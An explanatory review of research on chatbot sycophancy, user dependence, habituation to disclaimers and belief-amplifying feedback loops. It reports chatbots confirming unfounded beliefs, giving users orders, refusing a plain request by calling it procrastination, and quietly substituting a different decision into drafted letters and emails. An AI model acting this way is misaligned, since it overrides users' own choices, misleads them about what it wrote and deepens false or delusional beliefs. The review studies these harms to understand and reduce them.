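In the conversations with moderate or severe belief potential, users most often looked for confirmation of something they already suspected, got it, and built on it. The most common subject was what someone else thought or felt. Users described small signs to Claude, such as how long a person took to reply to a text, and Claude sometimes told them with complete certainty that the person loved them. Claude agreed too readily much more often than it made facts up. Most of these conversations escalated, as the user added beliefs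 or became surer of the first one.

Conversations about value judgements were mostly stable. Nearly all of these users asked for moral verdicts, usually on someone in their life or on their own conduct, and they tended to ask for the same kind of verdict repeatedly about one situation. Conversations about actions were also mostly stable, though a substantial number escalated. Users asked for a script or a decision, accepted it with a word like "perfect", and came back when they faced the next decision. A stable conversation can still be harmful, because a user can hand over dozens of decisions in a row without any one being bigger than the last.

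Users seldom pushed back in any of the three groups, though they did so a little more over actions. These findings are rough because Claude coded descriptions of sets of conversations, not each conversation. For beliefs, for example, it coded 132 descriptions covering 7,200 conversations.

Several of the findings also follow partly from the definitions. The instructions counted a lack of pushback towards a higher rating, and treated a conversation in which the user kept questioning Claude as appropriate. They defined the upper levels for value judgements and actions largely by how much the user asked Claude to judge or decide, so users in those groups would be expected to ask a lot. One listed sign of belief distortion was that the user gradually accepts increasingly confident claims, which accounts for some of the escalation.

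The best evidence that users participate therefore comes from the conversations about beliefs. Users mostly took an active part in these conversations, even though the researchers defined the category mainly by what Claude said, and it could have been full of people passively receiving bad information.

Lack of pushback is also common among people who ask for guidance, including the many who get good guidance. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked at about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, and in 15% on average across the other subjects.

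Pushing back doesn't reliably protect people either. In the same data, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic thinks pressure from the user makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. For example, a user might push back by objecting that Claude is being too kind to their partner, which won't improve the advice.

### Whether people hand over judgement voluntarily

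Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated". It attributes disempowerment to "people voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude going along with it instead of redirecting them. The evidence supports half of this conclusion, in that users did ask, often and explicitly, and nothing in the study suggests that Claude was pursuing an aim of its own.

But the study's own descriptions don't fit the claim that Claude never pushed. In one group of conversations about marriages, some users corrected Claude's picture of the relationship or said they had mixed feelings about their spouse. Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were playing down abuse. In another group, Claude gave orders such as "do this NOW". All these users had asked for help, but in the first group they were also trying to take back some of the judgement they had handed over, and Claude made that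 harder.

"Obliging" also understates Claude's part. The study's instructions give the example of a user unsure whether to take a job. If Claude asks what matters most to them and they reach their own conclusion, the study rates the conversation "none". The rating goes up if users keep asking and Claude keeps making decisions for them. The rates therefore measure both what users request and how Claude responds, so they don't count how many people wanted to stop thinking for themselves.

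Since the study looked at each conversation separately, it also can't show how a habit of asking began. A user who says "just tell me what to do" in December may have asked for help thinking things through in June, and received so many ready-made decisions that they stopped bothering. Or they may have asked friends, horoscopes and advice columns in the same way for years. The first history would make Claude partly responsible for the asking, and the second would not. (The study found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time in a separate sample, but that sample didn't follow individual users either.)

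Some users may have handed over a task without giving up any judgement that mattered to them. The researchers rated one group of about 50 conversations as moderate for actions because users had Claude write complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects. The users gave detailed instructions on format and tone, and asked for text that would get past AI detectors. These articles could well be bad for readers, but it is much less clear that the users were acting against their own values.

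In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic was studying its own product, which could have biased the results. Two of the four authors work outside the company, and the team presented the paper at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They also published their prompts so that others can run the same analysis on other chatbots. The findings are unflattering and include Claude confirming to users that intelligence agencies were following them. Any bias seems more likely to have affected the interpretation than the counts, but outsiders can't check either against the conversations, which are private.

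Three outside groups have since studied Claude's users with the same kind of tool, each designing its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could review their results for privacy, confidentiality, misuse and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in the findings. One of the groups, the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, found that in over half of conversations, people delegated something consequential, meaning it affected others or was hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word.

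These results suggest that users who accept everything are exceptions, which fits the low rates in the earlier study. They also show that people often delegate important things and usually stay in charge when they do. The Stanford researchers relied on Claude's classifications too, and Anthropic reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

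The biggest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Claude's users chose to ask, unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, so there is no control group to compare them with. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner may already be close to leaving, and would perhaps have left that week after talking to a friend. In the guidance conversations, 22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, but the transcripts don't show whose advice they took.

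People who seek out a verdict might be easier to influence than the participants in those experiments because they want an answer, or they might be harder to influence because they have already made up their minds and want agreement. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who were about to ask a chatbot for a decision and randomly assigning them to receive one or get help reaching their own.

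## What repeated use does to caution and dependence

A trial like that would cover one decision, but people who like the decision they get may well come back for another. Suppose the person with the difficult partner consults a chatbot about every quarrel for a year. The notice that chatbots make mistakes might make them hesitate at first, but after two months they might no longer read it. This is habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. They might start opening the app whenever their partner raises their voice, without ever deciding to, which is a habit. They might find it hard to settle anything about the relationship without asking the chatbot first, which is dependence. And they might get worse at calming a quarrel down because they no longer practise, which is a loss of skill.

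From the outside, all four can look like heavy use. Different observations would tell them apart:

| Change | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Habituation | The same warning prompts less checking the tenth time than the first, and a warning that looks different restores some of it |
| Habit | The person keeps asking in the usual situations, even when they know the answer or the chatbot has stopped being useful |
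| Dependence | Without the chatbot, the person finds it harder to decide or cope than they did before they started using it |
| Loss of skill | The person does worse on an unaided test than they used to, and worse than similar people who never used a chatbot |

Losing a skill is different from depending on the chatbot. People who rarely need a skill can lose it without becoming dependent, while others can judge as well as ever and still feel unable to act until the chatbot agrees. A person who checks thirty answers and finds them all correct has some evidence that the chatbot is reliable, so checking less after that may be a reasonable response rather than habituation.

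### Warnings and labels

The main reason to expect habituation comes from computer security. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) examines why the brain habituates to security warnings. Chatbot disclaimers seem prone to the same effect because, as *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out, they often accompany every answer, whatever its topic or risk. A notice that appears under both a recipe and a drug dose doesn't help the reader decide which to check. The same paper raises the possibility that users take a phrase like "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty. If so, the disclaimer could backfire the first time someone reads it, before users have become habituated to it.

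Labels that identify a text as AI-generated have had more testing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label made no detectable difference to the effect compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It might have removed a point or two of persuasion, but probably not much more.

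The experiment can't show whether labels become less effective with repetition, because each person saw only one message and the label had no measurable effect to begin with. The label also identified who wrote the message, but chatbot users already know that an AI wrote the answer. Calling the AI an "expert" may have reassured some readers.

Other experiments with labels have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. These results are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues if labels lower people's opinion of a source more than they lower its influence.

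Direct evidence on habituation to chatbot warnings is limited. None of these experiments showed people the same disclaimer for weeks and measured whether they checked less. A researcher could test this by attaching a disclaimer to a random half of a chatbot's answers for a month, planting some errors, and recording how many errors people caught with and without it. If the disclaimer helped in the first week but not in the fourth, that would be good evidence of habituation. For now, the claim that users stop noticing chatbot warnings is a reasonable guess based on how people respond to other warnings.

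### Habit and the wish to return

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that frequency of use and change in use over time are better signs of possible dependence than session length. Participants who considered themselves dependent said their use had "increased a lot", while the others said it had "increased a little". But people also use a tool more when they find it useful, so better evidence of a problem would be that they keep wanting to return to a chatbot they enjoy less and less.

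Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, through humour, claimed feelings and signs of personal interest, while others were cool and formal. They measured liking by asking participants how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting partly by asking how sad they felt when conversations ended.

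At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people came to like the relationship-seeking versions slightly less and the formal ones more. Sadness at parting from the chatbot rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the relationship-seeking ones. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed.

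Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect ordinary sadness about something ending. Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They describe this as a signal that dependency is forming. The 23% figure may overstate dependency, because everyone was placed in one of four groups, presumably including people whose ratings barely changed. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one, about one more person showed the pattern.

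The people in this trial grew used to the chatbot's charm, but ratings of its helpfulness stayed steady. The researchers didn't test whether participants also became less careful about its answers. They also didn't observe habit directly, since participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot every weekday.

A second trial measured where people would go for advice. In the longest of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People generally preferred to ask friends and family, but the sycophantic chatbot narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral one. The difference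 appeared early and persisted. This looks more like a quick change of preference than a habit built by repetition alone, because a habit would probably have kept widening the gap.

### Whether heavy use is a cause or a symptom

*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) distinguishes instrumental from relational dependence. A person with instrumental dependence comes to need the chatbot for tasks they used to do alone. Relational dependence is a tendency to put the chatbot ahead of other people. The longer trials mostly concern relational dependence, although someone who can't make a decision without asking the chatbot is closer to instrumental dependence.

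*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Whatever the style or topic, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

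The trial randomised the style and topic of the conversations but not the amount of use. Participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes, and a lonely person has more reason to keep talking, so the finding about heavy use is a correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ordinary use made people more or less dependent than no use would have.

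Following people for longer helps somewhat, because researchers can see which change comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports on more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Both directions are plausible, and both could occur in the same person.

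Not everyone gets more attached with repeated use. In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using chatbots altogether by the follow-up. The study also found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people.

Researchers can test whether use is a cause by taking the chatbot away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They used a browser extension to block more than thirty AI services, for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues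 questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. The two groups spent about the same time working.

This is better evidence that ordinary use causes some loneliness, because the people who stopped were chosen at random. The effect did not vary with how much time people had been spending with AI each day, but it was larger among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, possibly because the chatbot had become part of their routines.

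Two weeks after the block ended, people in the 14-day group also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, by about 0.18 standard deviations each. If that result holds up, it may be relevant to instrumental dependence, because the dependency-scale paper argues that regularly handing judgement to a chatbot can make people see their own thinking as inadequate. The result is tentative because the difference hadn't appeared at the end of the block, only 442 of the 625 people answered the later survey, and managing two weeks without AI may itself make people feel competent.

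The experiment also provides little evidence about severe dependence. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have put off anyone who felt they couldn't manage without it. Even among these volunteers, 49 of the 263 who finished the 14-day condition broke the rules at least once, despite an $80 bonus for complying. Some may have needed the chatbot and others may have opened it out of habit. Diaries could help distinguish these motives, which a count of violations can't do. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), researchers asked 11 knowledge workers in South Korea to avoid chatbots for four days and write at least five diary entries a day. Adding diaries like these to a large randomised trial in which people give up AI would be a good way to observe dependence as it happens.

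### Dependence in real conversations

Severe dependence occurs in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and rated dependence as mild when users habitually checked the chatbot or felt discomfort without it, moderate when they had difficulty functioning without it, and severe when they could not function without it. About 3,850 conversations, roughly 1 in 390, were moderate or severe. Many of these users consulted Claude compulsively or worried about reaching their message limit. In one group of severe cases, users asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first.

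Most users in these conversations had some human support, and Claude filled the gaps. In about a quarter of the conversations, the user's other support had collapsed. Some users dismissed therapy or family as unhelpful, and some avoided other sources of support even though Claude recommended them. A few had strong support and still relied heavily on Claude.

It is harder here than in the trials to tell whether relying on a chatbot causes a person's difficulties or is a symptom of them. Someone who can't decide whether to shower or eat first may be severely depressed, and might have been just as stuck without Claude, or more so. The only evidence in a transcript of what happens when Claude is unavailable is what the user says about it.

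Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The amplifying factors, especially vulnerability, also became more common. All the rates stayed below 10%.

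It would be easy to read this as people growing more dependent, but the researchers give several other explanations:

- **Topics.** Conversations about high-risk subjects such as relationships became more common. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those subjects.
- **Who gives ratings.** More vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.
- **Fewer ordinary failures.** As models improve, users have fewer basic mistakes to complain about, so other conversations make up more of the sample.
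- **Openness.** Users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles.
- **New models.** The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it unfolded over several months, whereas a new model acting alone should have produced a sudden step.

If the explanation about failures is right, the share of potentially disempowering conversations could rise without any increase in their number. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 40 are complaints about broken code. If better models halve the complaints and nothing else changes, those 5 conversations become about 6% of the remaining 80. Only the explanation about openness involves repeated use changing the user, and even that change could be healthy.

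### Loss of skill

The evidence of skill loss in these studies is mostly self-reported. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) reports interviews with 36 long-term users, of whom 28 named overreliance as a risk. One, a doctoral student who used the programming language R for statistics, had routinely asked ChatGPT for finished code and then found they had forgotten how to write it. The student cut back over about two years and now uses the chatbot mainly as a starting point and for tasks that don't have to be completely accurate. Their lab has since banned it for data input and generating text.

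The account fits a loss of skill well, though nobody tested the student before and after. It also shows why loss of skill and dependence need separate tests. The student lost ability but could still recognise the problem and change course, while someone who feels helpless without a chatbot might do well on a coding test.

### When the chat history overrides the user

Changing course can be harder when earlier exchanges also shape the chatbot's answers. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, describes "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant builds up a picture of the user from earlier exchanges and lets it override the user's current request without permission. In one case from a collection of public reports, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the request procrastination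 and refused.

The difference between this and helpful memory is the user's permission. In another report, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece, the assistant declined, using the chat history to protect the programmer's skill. The programmer was delighted.

To test the idea, Yang had six models each hold ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. The models supplied a usable message in 197 of 270 runs, ranging from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all 45 for GPT-5.5. Of those 197 messages, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology. When five of the models received the same requests with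 no earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times.

In a second scenario, a founder talked through taking a company public, decided against it and asked for an email telling the board that the company would stay private. Only 9 of 90 responses contained that email. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a different decision, such as a pause.

Resistance isn't always a fault. The executive gave no reason for the reversal, and a good human assistant might also have asked about it. A question like this could save someone from sending a cruel message to their partner. The quiet substitution is harder to defend because the user may not notice it.

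Yang then tested what people do when this happens, in a study of 360 American adults using a scripted assistant. Participants managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to others. After another investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. Although the full text was on the screen, 45 people sent that letter and only 7 sent a cancellation. When the assistant did as asked, 53 of 60 sent a cancellation. People who received the substituted letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

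The figure of 45 overstates how many people acted against their wishes, because 34 of them said afterwards that they did want a suspension, while 11 still wanted to cancel. The letter may have changed some minds, but many participants weren't firmly committed to begin with. Even with the compliant assistant, 26 of 60 ended up preferring a suspension. Participants also had no real money at stake and couldn't edit the letter. Everyone had the same history with the assistant, so this last experiment shows only how a substituted letter affects people. The evidence that history causes substitution comes from the tests on models, which used one long conversation rather than months of stored memories.

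The work also describes how past use can constrain someone who has not become dependent. Suppose the person with the difficult partner has complained to the chatbot for months and now decides, entirely on their own, to send a warm apology. The chatbot's draft may still contain a reproach, which will reach the partner unless the person reads the draft carefully enough to catch it.

Yang recommends that when a draft departs from the request in an important way, the assistant say so outside the draft and get the user's approval. But when the scripted assistant paused to ask whether participants wanted its opinion, only 61% went on to send a letter, compared with 88% when it complied without asking. Yang would therefore keep such pauses for high-stakes decisions. Another reason to limit them is that users who had to approve a notice on every draft might soon stop reading the notices.

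## How a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs in conversation

A chat history can work against users who have changed their minds, as in Yang's experiments. It can also push users further in the direction they were already going. With the difficult partner, this could happen in four steps:

1. The user states a suspicion, for example that the partner came home late because they are hiding something.
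2. The chatbot affirms the suspicion and perhaps adds to it, by remarking that lateness and silence together often point to secrecy.
3. The reply joins the text that the chatbot reads before it writes its next answer.
4. The user returns with a stronger claim, such as that the partner has been lying for months, and the process starts again from there.

The third step follows from how chatbots work. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model receives the entire conversation so far on every turn. That text includes the chatbot's earlier guesses alongside the facts, and nothing marks them as guesses unless the chatbot hedged at the time.

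The second step has several possible causes. Training on people's ratings probably makes chatbots more likely to agree. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that a useful chatbot has to revise its answers when users tell it something new. If the user mentions that the partner works nights, the chatbot should reconsider what the lateness means. On their account, a chatbot is sycophantic about facts when it gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence justifies. They found that some of the same internal parts of a model support both deference and useful updating, so suppressing deference may also impair useful updating.

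Dohnány and colleagues call the process "bidirectional belief amplification" and compare it to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Much of the evidence concerns people with delusions, and some of their cases have led to lawsuits. It is less clear how often the same thing happens with an everyday suspicion about a partner.

### A small model of the loop

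This model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data. Let u be how strongly the user endorses a false claim, and c how strongly the chatbot's messages endorse it. After each round, the new values are:

u′ = a·u + b·c

c′ = d·c + e·u

The share of the user's endorsement that would last to the next round without the chatbot's influence is a, and d is the equivalent share for the chatbot. Both are below 1, so either side's endorsement would fade if the other stopped contributing. The term b is how strongly the chatbot's endorsement adds to the user's, and e is how strongly the user's adds to the chatbot's.

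To see when endorsement grows, hold u fixed for a moment. The chatbot's endorsement settles where its loss each round, (1 − d)·c, equals its gain, e·u, which gives c = e·u/(1 − d). The user then gains b·e·u/(1 − d) per round and loses (1 − a)·u. The gain is larger when:

b·e > (1 − a)(1 − d)

With a = 0.8 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If b and e are both 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.04 and endorsement grows. If b is only 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.01 and endorsement dies out, although the chatbot is exactly as agreeable as before. The table shows the user's endorsement when the user starts at 1 and the chatbot at 0:

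| Round | b = 0.2 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 1.95 | 0.09 |

Even in the case where endorsement grows, it falls at first because the chatbot starts out neutral and takes time to agree with the user. Endorsement doesn't pass its starting level until round 18, so anyone who tested this chatbot with five-round conversations would conclude that it calms people down.

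The model leaves out a great deal, including that people sleep, talk to friends and come across evidence. It also lets endorsement grow forever, while real people reach a limit. The equations don't depend on the claim being false, so the same loop would also make someone surer of a suspicion that happened to be right.

### Whether careful reasoning protects the user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loop catches only careless people by simulating a user who draws perfectly logical conclusions from what the chatbot tells her. She starts out undecided between two possibilities, such as vaccines being safe or dangerous. In each round she voices an opinion, which is more likely to be the one she currently favours. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each pointing towards the truth 60%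 of the time. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one gives whatever reply best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up.

A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial should multiply her odds in favor of a side by 1.5 for each fact she hears supporting it. She reaches 99% confidence after hearing 12 more facts for one side than for the other, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing with her can supply those quickly.

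Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the false answer. With a chatbot that was sycophantic in every reply, half of them did, and the other half became sure of the truth for equally bad reasons. The risk was measurably higher even when one reply in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer of these users. The sycophantic chatbot's agreement with users therefore did harm beyond that of the false statements alone.

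Stopping the chatbot from making things up helped, but some users still spiralled because it could choose which true facts to report. In this model, if vaccines are safe, only 40% of the facts suggest they are dangerous. But a chatbot that can choose between two facts will have at least one that suggests danger 64% of the time, and it can report that one truthfully.

Warning the user also reduced the risk without removing it. Warned users soon noticed when a chatbot agreed nearly all the time, and they discounted what it told them, but they had more trouble detecting one that agreed about half the time or less. Something similar seems to have happened to Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues report that he came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

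The unwarned user is "ideal" only in its reasoning, which starts from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Neither simulated user can ask a doctor or read a newspaper. The simulations show that a false belief can grow without any error in logic, which is a reason not to assume that everyone who spirals is gullible, but they don't measure how often this happens to real people.

### Experiments with simulated and real users

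Dohnány and colleagues looked for this feedback loop in simulated conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Each conversation began with a worker wondering whether their team had gone to lunch without them on purpose. The researchers told the simulated workers to be paranoid to different degrees and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns, the chatbot's ratings predicted the rating of the worker's next message (a coefficient of 0.37, where 0 would mean no link), and the worker's ratings predicted the chatbot's (0.45), after allowing for how paranoid each side's messages already were.

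The simulation provides reasonable evidence about the chatbot's half of the loop (e in the small model) but little about the user's half (b), because the worker was also a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini tends to continue a text in the same tone, so two copies can drift together for reasons unrelated to human psychology. A real worker might remember that the same colleagues had invited them last week, or might get bored and end the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users can't reveal much about human thinking, and they present the results as groundwork for studies with people.

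One experiment with real people, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), bears on b. Participants reported which way they leaned on several decisions, and some then talked to a chatbot. Compared with no chat, a sycophantic chatbot made people on both sides more confident in their own leaning. An ordinary chatbot seemed to have the reverse effect, though that result was weaker. Participants could end the conversations after two and a half minutes, so the experiment shows one turn of the loop but not whether repeated turns produce a spiral.

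A chatbot can also weaken a false belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In one of its studies, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 for three rounds. So whether a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs depends on what the chatbot contributes, and length alone doesn't make a conversation about a strange idea dangerous.

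### The logs of 19 people who spiralled

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They studied existing conversations because researchers can't ethically assign people to a month of delusional conversation. Some participants belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and others came through contacts in the media. Many believed that their chatbot was sentient, or that they had made a great scientific discovery with it. At least ten had mostly used the older model GPT-4o.

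The study measured what people wrote, which is only a rough guide to what they believed. A language model read each message along with the three before it, and marked the message as endorsing a delusion if it showed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes, fiction and figures of speech. It marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. Three people checked a sample and agreed with one another only moderately. By their most common judgement, about a third of the marked user messages in the sample were not delusional.

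Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The table gives estimates for the effect's four possible pathways, converted from the study's logarithmic scale. The odds are the chance that a message is delusional divided by the chance that it isn't.

| Pathway | Effect of one delusional message on the odds for the next | Half-life, in turns | Average combined effect of all earlier messages |
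|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | × 1.7 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to own later messages | × 2.1 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | × 2.6 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longer and built up. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its own earlier messages had raised the odds of a delusion more than sevenfold. Users' own earlier messages had an effect that large in only 3% of their messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user pushes it.

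In the small model, this corresponds to a high d. With b at 0.05, endorsement died out when d was 0.9. If d rises to 0.98, the right-hand side of the condition falls to 0.004 and endorsement grows, even though the user is no more trusting. A chatbot that sticks to what it has already written can therefore sustain a belief in a fairly sceptical user. This gives designers a reason to test whether their chatbots can recover from bad answers as well as avoid them.

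Mehta and colleagues also conclude that chatbots influence users for longer than users influence chatbots. The estimated half-lives do differ in that direction, but both are shorter than one turn. The chatbots' larger average effect on users is partly due to chatbots sending more delusional messages than users did. The averages for the three smaller pathways are too uncertain to rank.

### How far the logs support a two-way loop

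Mehta and colleagues tested whether the influence ran both ways by removing the pathway from chatbot to user and refitting the model. The refitted model predicted users' messages much less accurately, and the difference was far too large to be chance. This counts against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed people who would have written the same things anyway. With so many messages, however, even a weak link would produce a statistically significant difference.

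An earlier message can predict a later one without causing it. If someone uses one conversation for recipes and another for a theory of the universe, the chatbot's messages may be delusional throughout the second because the user keeps it on that subject. The statistical model allows for differences between people but not between conversations, so what it measures as the chatbot's influence on itself could be the effect of a steady topic. The labels may add to this problem because the language model was given the three previous messages when it labeled each one, so one delusional message could affect the next three labels.

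There is some independent experimental evidence that a chatbot's earlier answers shape its later ones. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested chatbots with memory of past conversations, varying whether the assistant had originally supported or challenged a user's mistake. With a memory system called Zep, earlier challenges cut later sycophancy on moral questions from 24.8% to 15.7%. With another, Mem0, they made almost no difference (43.7% and 42.1%). A chatbot's past stance can therefore affect its later answers, but how much depends on what the deployer's memory system keeps.

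The sample was also bound to contain spirals. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the same group's logs for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* and left out any that showed no sign of delusion. Such a sample can show what happens once a belief has taken hold, but not how many people raise a strange idea with a chatbot and drop it the next day. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the estimate doesn't show whether the signs came before the chatbot use.

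Chatbots may well have started some users' psychosis. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that people who are already vulnerable use chatbots more intensively, which then makes their condition worse. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that at one large medical centre, 61% of the cases researchers linked to chatbots involved people in their first episode of psychosis. First episodes also happen to people who have never used a chatbot, so this figure doesn't prove that chatbots started the psychosis.

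*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reviews this literature and finds no reported case that establishes a causal link. In one case report, a patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could also explain the relapse.

Mehta and colleagues had no comparison group of people who discussed similar ideas with other humans, so it is unclear how much of the pattern in the logs is specific to chatbots. People can also spiral together. Chandra and colleagues mention subordinates who always agree with a powerful boss, and teenage friends who become more anxious and depressed by repeatedly validating each other's negative thoughts.

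Chatbots could strengthen a user's beliefs more than human listeners do. Augustin and colleagues point out that human listeners get tired or irritated and eventually change the subject, while a chatbot will continue for as long as the user does. They also cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which AI systems amplified people's biases in perception and emotion more than other people did. Those systems weren't chatbots, so the comparison is only indirect. A better test would have people discuss the same mild suspicion with either a chatbot or a stranger for several days, and measure each evening how sure they were.

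### Confirmation without belief

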